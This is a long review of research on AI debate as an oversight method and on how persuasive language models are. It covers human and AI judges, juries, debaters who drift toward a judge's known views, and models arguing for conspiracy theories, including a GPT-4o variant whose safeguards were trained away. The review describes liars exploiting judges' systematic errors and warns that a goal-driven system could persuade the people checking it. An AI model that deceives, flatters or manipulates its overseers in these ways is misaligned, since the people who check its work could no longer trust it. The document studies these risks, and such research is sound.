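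Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. For example, a person who knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options gets about 55 right. If that person instead asks a model about the other 60, and the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, they get 79 right together without the person checking anything the model wrote. Once the model knows everything the person knows, this strategy is no more accurate than the model alone. The link with conversation length is weak evidence by itself, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. The researchers found no such link on questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full.

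They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, and half also read a short argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than if they had just accepted its answers. Those who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

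The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the answers were usually but not always correct. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

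GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so after hours of checking they were about as accurate as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. Domain experts later judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the mistake.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer, which justifies a limited increase in confidence. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of an answer, and her research would turn up a contradiction in 30% of cases where the answer is wrong and 5% of cases where it is right. She should become 80% sure if she finds nothing and 33% sure if she finds a contradiction. Her average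 confidence in the wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to about 66%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model. However, GPT-4 made only 12 mistakes, and those may have been unusually hard to detect.

Neither experiment tested a multi-turn debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that argued for its own answer. They also warn that a judge may be biased before reading the debate. A judge who is asked whether a powerful model is safe can guess the model's answer, and may already trust it because the model has been right about so much else.

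### Judges and debaters with opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had AI systems argue about factual claims, in debates or as single consultants. The systems could cite evidence, but the judges could not look at the sources. The researchers also tested AI judges on 184 claims about the climate. About four-fifths of those claims were true, so a judge who accepted everything would score about 80%.

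The researchers concluded that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* adds that the human judges in Rahman's experiment improved less than the judges in its own experiment, but started from a higher level. AI judges playing a person with specified beliefs were more accurate than the human judges.

Moral dilemmas and questions of opinion have no answer key, so debates about them can show only what persuades a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four language models for their views on 300 such questions several times, in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four were consistent. The models then debated each other, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

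Before some debates, the researchers described to the debater a judge who disagreed with it, then let the debater choose a side. Debaters often switched to the judge's view, but they rarely switched sides when they knew nothing about the judge. In the 2018 game, where debaters choose their own answers, this habit could lead both to give the answer the judge already believes, and neither would then have a reason to correct it.

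The debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But in one of the two debate formats, the judge, Haiku, gave about 84% of its verdicts on a given question to the same side, whichever debater argued for it. If the debaters shared many of Haiku's opinions, a debater defending its own view was usually defending Haiku's too, and might have won for that reason.

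This would also fit the finding that GPT-5, when it compared single arguments without choosing a winner, rated those that went against the writer's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. Either way, the arguments GPT-5 rated higher were not the ones that won the debates.

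#### Who speaks first

Speaking order is another source of systematic error. When Carro and colleagues' debaters took turns, so that the second could answer the first within each round, Haiku, the judge, favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Having both write at the same time removes this extra chance to reply, but the judge still reads one argument before the other.

In the later experiments, small open models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Showing each debate in both orders stops a debater from benefiting from this bias, but it doesn't make the judge accurate. Gemma's average over the two orders was about 48%, no better than chance.

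### An experiment with 507 people

María Victoria Carro and her colleagues used human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten technologies that most people know little about, and recruited roughly 690 people for five experiments. They analysed the answers of 507 after excluding the rest for reasons such as failing an attention check.

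Participants first chose between two general beliefs, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. Someone with the false general belief is more likely to accept the false specific claim.

In one experiment, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In another, 80 people questioned a single copy that argued for either the true claim or the false one. Everyone then chose between the two claims again, without looking anything up.

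After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase even after correction for multiple tests. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence rose in both groups, from 58 to 68 points out of 100 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy. One-sided argument therefore made people more certain but not more accurate, much as online research did in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

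#### How much of the gain came from debate

The debate group's accuracy began below 50%, while the consultancy group's began almost exactly at 50%. Random answering moves a group's accuracy towards 50% wherever it starts. If everyone in the debate group had tossed a coin after reading, the group's accuracy would have risen by about 9 of the reported 16 points without anyone learning anything.

That would be too harsh an account, because 69 of the 92 people kept their first answer. If the 23 who changed had been a random selection of the group, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

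| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Of these, still right at the end | 34 (89%) | 23 (56%) |
| Wrong at the start | 54 of 92 | 39 of 80 |
| Of these, right at the end | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |
| Right at the end | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from people who were right to begin with. Nearly all of them stayed right after a debate, while almost half of those in consultancy gave up the correct answer. Debate did not correct a larger share of mistakes. Nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for a false claim, and the opponent in a debate seems to have protected people from being misled.

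The most direct comparison is between the final scores, 57.6% for the debate group and 48.8% for the other. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 9 points or more about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a 6-point disadvantage for debate to a 24-point advantage. If both groups had started at 50% and changed their answers at the rates in the table, the gap would have been about 14 points, with a margin of error that only just excludes zero. A study would need nearly 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points.

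Two of the other experiments give better evidence that debate helps people. In these, 232 participants read the same kind of debate and then joined a group discussion. They began at 51% and had reached 59% before the discussion, an improvement that a drift towards 50% cannot explain. A gain of about 8 points is therefore more believable than one of 16. It is also smaller than the gains in Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories.

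People with a false general belief improved most in the original debate group, from 20% to 44% correct, but were still wrong more than half the time. After the debate, the researchers also asked 89 people about a different claim on the same technology, and 58% answered correctly. The benefit may carry over to related questions, as the researchers suggest, but 58% of 89 people is not clearly above chance.

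An honest model would have been more useful to these people than a debate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, chose the right claim 93% of the time before reading any arguments. But debate is meant for situations where nobody can assume the model is honest.

### AI judges with a planted belief

Most of the AI judges already knew the facts in these debates, so the researchers told them to adopt a general belief that was true in half the cases and false in the rest.

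With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate strengthened whichever belief the judge had been given. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for judges given the false one. Consultancy weakened both beliefs, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% for judges given the true belief and rising from 11% to 21% for those given the false one. One explanation is that a debate always includes arguments for the judge's belief, whereas a single consultant may argue only against it.

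Results differed for other models. Debate raised overall accuracy from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for GPT-5.2. None of the three small open models improved significantly in any version of the test. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% even without a planted belief.

These results are better evidence of how models follow instructions than of prejudice. The researchers told the judges to answer from a given point of view, ignore their general knowledge, and change their minds only if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that these instructions may seem contradictory to a model. A model that sticks to a false belief may be playing its assigned role well, which is one reason to be careful about using AI judges in place of people.

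### Juries

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show in theory that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win (*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, 2026). They propose diverse juries as a possible defence, because several judges with different weaknesses might be harder to fool than a single judge with predictable ones.

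To see why diversity matters, suppose that the judge who is always wrong about 5% of questions joins a jury that decides by majority vote, and that every other member is also wrong about 5% of questions. The table gives the chance that a liar has at least one final question available on which the jury will vote the wrong way.

| Final questions to choose from | One judge, or any jury with identical errors | Three judges with unrelated errors | Five judges with unrelated errors |
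|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 52% | 11% |

Adding judges to a jury helps a great deal if their errors are unrelated, but not at all if their errors are identical. Even when the errors are unrelated, a liar with enough questions to choose from may still find one that most of the jury gets wrong. Real juries will fall between these two cases, because people who grew up with the same schools and newspapers share many mistakes.

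#### Voting among people

Carro's group simulated 72 three-person juries by combining the separate answers of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43% of these juries before the debate and 63% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65%, or two more juries.

Majority voting makes a jury more accurate than its members when they are usually right and less accurate when they are usually wrong, which is why the 20-point gain looks much larger than the gain for individuals. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority verdict will be right 63% of the time. The juries performed about as well as this calculation predicts.

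Shared beliefs limited how accurate voting could be. The final vote was right in 83% of juries where most members had started with the true general belief, and in 42% of those where most had started with the false one.

#### Discussion after the debate

In another experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate online for up to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike in the groups that solved the puzzle about Linda, no one in these groups could prove the answer, because everyone had read the same short debate and had no sources.

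People who discussed the debate with two AI systems, one arguing for each claim, went from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance.

#### Uniform and mixed panels of AI judges

The researchers also built panels of three or seven AI judges with planted beliefs. In uniform panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. Uniform panels of three were right 54% of the time when the judges voted, compared with 50% when they discussed the case and then answered separately. When panels had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during discussion. The researchers counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for most of that fall.

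In uniform panels of seven, judges in the minority who held the true belief gave in to the majority and dropped the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in the minority who held the false belief adopted the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, which combined five models and gave the judges different backgrounds, judges in the minority dropped a correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time.

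Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 51% to 48%. This fits the argument for diverse juries, but the mixed panels also included models that had judged these debates better than Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels were more accurate before the debate began, and some of their judges held on less firmly to the planted false belief. A few better-informed members could have produced the same gain without any benefit from diversity itself. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing each mixed panel with a uniform panel made up of copies of its best member.

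Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy in any of these formats. This matches the prediction in the table above for uniform panels voting on a shared false belief. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels, where the predicted benefit is largest. Their debaters each had to defend a claim chosen in advance, so they did not look for questions that a particular panel would get wrong. Voudouris and colleagues regard resistance to such searches as crucial, and a jury that does well on ordinary claims may still fail against debaters who have trained against it.

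## AI systems that argue with people: how far they persuade and how accurate they are

Someone who discusses politics with a chatbot usually does so without an opposing debater or fellow jurors. The conversation is closest to consultancy, although the person forms an opinion and does not have to give a verdict. Researchers can check the factual claims a model makes in support of a political position even when the position itself cannot be marked right or wrong. Some trials also concern beliefs that are almost certainly false.

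### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports probably the largest of these trials. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

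The versions the researchers tested moved people by an average of 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message from it moved them by 6.1. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

The researchers found that larger models were more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, so OpenAI's further training seems to have mattered more than size.

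Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. Teaching open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. The second method was best-of-N sampling, which Khan and colleagues had used to strengthen their debaters. Here, each reply was chosen from at least 12 candidates, which added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3. The method also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

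Many people worry that a model could tailor its arguments to a particular listener. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Salvi and colleagues' study of GPT-4 as one that stresses this danger. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own trial, giving the model personal data made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. The data included people's existing opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and party.

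The instructions mattered more. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions, and the most effective set told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models given this set moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including *moral reframing*, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

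### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers had a language model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, in the sense of scoring above 50 out of 100. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

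| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o, −10 and −14 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments |

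The second row shows that greater accuracy does not always reduce persuasiveness. The last row is the oddest, because an instruction to use facts produced more falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instruction greatly increased the number of checkable claims, from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25 for the newer GPT-4o. A model that has to make so many claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

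They call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*, and they think it explains much of these models' persuasive power. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves.

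The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive system, and 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in the average conversation.

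False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, and might just be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

The first of these tests is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one extra falsehood even in a conversation with 25 claims. The second is consistent with false claims persuading about as well as true ones. That is still a problem for listeners, who would need to give false claims less weight to end up with more accurate beliefs.

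### Against champion debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on producing many claims quickly, a machine has an advantage over a person who has to type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured that advantage in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In three of the four experiments, the topics were ten positions on British policy. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use facts and evidence.

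The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament that had started with 1,154 people, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The canvassers had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

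The researchers tried to help the debaters perform as well as they could. The debaters voted on which positions to argue for, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's, and the best performer won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | The AI's lead over them |
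|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders was reliably more persuasive than the average AI.

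#### Coaching the debaters

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

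#### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to arrive, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The researchers therefore limited the AI to human length and speed in some conversations. In those, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

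So when the AI could write no more than a human, it was about as persuasive as the best humans in the trial. A word limit had also restrained the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained.

The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but found the AI more human. The limit also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. Other evidence also suggests that the number of claims matters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it predicted 89% of the variation in their persuasive effects, and was a better predictor than the number of words.

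Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the claims are. If so, a speaker's success in persuading people would be especially poor evidence that the speaker is right.

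The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effects less well than the total number of claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

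#### Asking for money

Changing what people do may be harder than changing their stated views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. In their fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

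Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude about 21 pence more. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves because that strategy had worked before. The canvassers might have done better in speech, where they could respond to facial expressions or tone of voice. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also an easier decision than setting up a monthly payment.

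### Winning a debate and changing an opinion

The same debaters might have done better in the format they had trained for, competitive debate, where speakers take turns and judges decide who argued better, whether or not they were persuaded. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 six-turn debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the speakers were.

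The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality.

This contest is much closer than the one in the conversations. One reason may be that Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is weaker than the models the champions faced. Another may be that a debater can answer the model's claims, while a person talking with it alone has to find the weak points. A trial using the same model and topics in both formats could separate these explanations.

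The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether that was the human or the model. It isn't clear whether they came to believe a side because it argued better, or thought it argued better because they had come to believe it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Some researchers have used these models to persuade people out of false beliefs. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes DebunkBot, a chatbot from 2024 that asks people to explain a conspiracy theory they believe and then responds to their particular reasons for believing it. It reduced belief in well-known theories, such as those about UFOs and the Illuminati. Later variations of the experiment suggested that DebunkBot persuaded people mostly through facts and evidence, and that its arguments were still effective when people thought they came from a human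 expert.

A chatbot discussing the Illuminati can draw on decades of investigations and rebuttals, but much less material is available in the days after a shooting. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested DebunkBot soon after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were Americans who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. Some talked with the chatbot for about seven minutes, some read a list of known facts, and some discussed an unrelated topic with an AI.

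DebunkBot lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points after both events, compared with the unrelated conversation. The list of facts lowered it by about 1 point. The effect did not reliably differ between Republicans and Democrats.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on facts than it had with older theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence, asked what would change their minds, and pointed out that missing information is not proof of a cover-up. People's trust in the official explanation did not increase, perhaps because there wasn't one yet. In the Kirk case, where the authorities had released more information, the chatbot argued much as it did about the older theories.

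The follow-up surveys gave mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Participants who had talked with DebunkBot about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no significant effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, but participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that secret groups control world events.

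These experiments can't show that the truth has an advantage, because DebunkBot always argued against the theory. In terms of the consultancy formula, they measure something like p_T, the chance that a speaker succeeds when right, but not p_F, the chance that a speaker succeeds when wrong. A persuader that moves people by 7 points in either direction would have produced the same results. It would also have made people doubt any theory that later turned out to be true, although doubt is often the most reasonable response when little is known.

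### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how well a model could persuade people to believe or doubt conspiracy theories. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. On average, participants were about 55% confident in their theory at the start. An AI system with web access fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false and 2% true.

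In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training. In the second, they used the ordinary version, which tried to promote conspiracy theories just as readily, doing so in 97% of the conversations. The instructions in both experiments allowed the model to lie. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

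The sum and difference of the average shifts play the same roles as those of p_T and p_F, although the shifts are not probabilities. If all the theories are false and a coin toss decides which side the model takes, the model's persuasiveness is half the sum of the two shifts, and the net movement towards the truth is half their difference. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations.

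| Model | Shift towards the truth when arguing against the theory | Shift away from the truth when arguing for it | Persuasiveness | Net movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | 12.9 | −0.8 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | +0.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 11.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 | +3.2 |

In the first two experiments, a model that was free to lie moved people by about 12 or 13 points whichever side it argued, and the difference between the two sides could easily be due to chance. Its success in persuading people was therefore no evidence that it was right.

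In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, a difference the averages don't show. Of these people, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Many people came to think that a false theory might be partly true, while a smaller number gave up a false theory almost completely.

The two sides also differed in more than accuracy. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the model arguing against a theory had to contradict them, while the model arguing for it could encourage them. They rated the model arguing for the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. These differences may have cancelled out an advantage of arguing for the truth. Testing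 this would require true claims that sound unlikely as well as false ones.

#### What a ban on lying does

Telling the AI to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. The share of plainly false claims in the arguments for a theory fell from 23% to 6%.

This can be consistent with the finding in *Science* that false claims don't persuade people more than true ones do, because some positions have more true facts to support them than others. People on either side of a debate about raising the minimum wage have plenty to choose from. Someone who argues that aircraft are spraying the population with mind-altering chemicals has few, so a ban on lying takes away much of the case.

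The change seems to come from the truthful model having weaker claims rather than fewer, since conversations contained about 12 relevant, checkable claims in all three experiments, averaged over both sides. The truthful model may also have argued less forcefully because its instructions asked it to be both accurate and persuasive.

Even the truthful model moved people about 5 points towards theories that were nearly always false. Some of its claims were still wrong, but carefully selected true facts can also mislead, as when the consultant for New York talks only about snowstorms.

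#### Correcting the damage

If the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants after the conversation that it had misled them. A second AI then rebutted the model's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. The second AI acted like an opponent in a debate, but only after the conversation was over. But participants also learned that somebody had deliberately deceived them, which an opponent in a debate can allege but usually can't prove. Outside an experiment, people might never receive such a correction.

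Costello and colleagues also report more hopeful results. The AI's arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while its arguments for one had little effect. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But refusals protect only the people who use that model, and the first experiment shows that extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

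### From paid volunteers to voters

In nearly all these trials, the researchers paid people to read what a chatbot wrote. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend between $48 and $75 to persuade one voter with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The conversation itself may cost almost nothing, but reaching voters remains expensive, so the saving is at most about half.

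The researchers who ran the trials agree with much of this. Conversations in the study with champion debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people are likely to spend that long arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later, when participants received another pound.

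The effect on an election depends on how many voters have these conversations. As a rough calculation, if one voter in 50 has a conversation that moves them by 13 points, average opinion across the electorate moves by about a quarter of a point. If only 2 of those 13 points remain by election day, the average moves by 0.04 points. A campaign could do better by choosing undecided voters or by talking to people in the last week, but most voters would still never have such a conversation.

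Some trials, however, have tested support for candidates rather than abstract policies. In a 2025 *Nature* study, people talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Simon, these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and the AI again seemed to persuade people by presenting relevant facts. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that in the American part, which had more than 2,000 participants, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

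This makes it less likely that the effects exist only for issues people care little about. It doesn't answer Simon's main objection, because the researchers still arranged the conversations. Someone who moves 3.9 points towards a candidate also may not vote for her. A campaign could test the whole process, from contact to vote, by choosing at random which voters its chatbot contacts, counting those who ignore it, and comparing the results between areas.

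Another reply is that people already give chatbots their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use them every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A company that runs a popular chatbot would not have to pay to reach people, and it could choose which positions its models argue for. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or weaken as people get used to them.

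The difficulty of getting people's attention also limits good uses of persuasive AI. DebunkBot helps only if people who suspect a cover-up are willing to discuss it with a machine. But this difficulty gives little protection to people who check the work of AI systems, because they have to read what those systems write. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with goals of its own could use persuasion on these people.

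## Using debate to study AI persuasion

Trials like these became possible only once models could hold a conversation. In 2019 they could not, so Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the AI roles. Two people debate and a third decides, and the researchers need no expertise in machine learning. The idea comes from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in software design, in which a person secretly does the work of a machine that doesn't exist yet, but in Irving and Askell's version everyone knows the debaters are human.

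Each experiment tests whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If researchers picked debaters at random, honesty might win only because nobody had practised lying, so the debaters must train against each other before researchers measure how well the judge does.

### Debates with people in the AI roles

Irving and Askell tried this with the hidden photograph of a cat or dog. In their published example, the picture shows a puppy. The liar marks part of its floppy ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that the cat's head would then be next to it, but there is only brick there. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks begin, but the area is all one colour, and the liar resigns.

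The honest side usually won, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result, because a judge could catch a human liar in ways that might not work on an AI system. For example, a judge could give both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, and a human liar would probably stumble.

Irving and Askell also held debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who had watched the debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next, about quantum computing, a judge could ask questions throughout, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. Every judge identified the honest debater, though Irving and Askell don't treat one informal debate as data.

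These attempts led to nine criteria for a good test question, the last two of them optional:

1. The researchers know the right answer.
2. The wrong answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the right one beforehand.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A full proof would not fit within the debate's length limit.
5. The judge can check some of the facts.
6. Nothing in the debaters' manner, such as hesitation or tone of voice, reveals who is lying.
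7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics.
8. The question tests a known bias.
9. The question resembles the real tasks for which people would use AI.

The question about Rome and New York fails the fourth criterion, because one line from an atlas settles it. A coin toss that only the debaters saw fails the fifth, because the judge has nothing to check. The photograph game meets most of the criteria, but it is unrealistic and makes it too easy to catch a human liar. Meeting all nine at once is hard. For example, experts who know enough to debate an interesting question may have spent their careers trying to tell the truth, and may be bad at arguing for something they believe is false.

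### What changed when models could argue

Psychologists who study live arguments have often relied on confederates, people who secretly work for the researcher and follow a script or defend an assigned side. Confederates get tired, differ in skill and can handle only a few topics. An AI model can argue about hundreds of topics with thousands of people at once.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) builds on experiments with door-to-door canvassers, but puts a chatbot in an online survey. Some participants talked about immigration policy with the chatbot, others received human persuasion, and a placebo group received neither. Both kinds of persuasion worked, and their effects were still measurable five weeks later.

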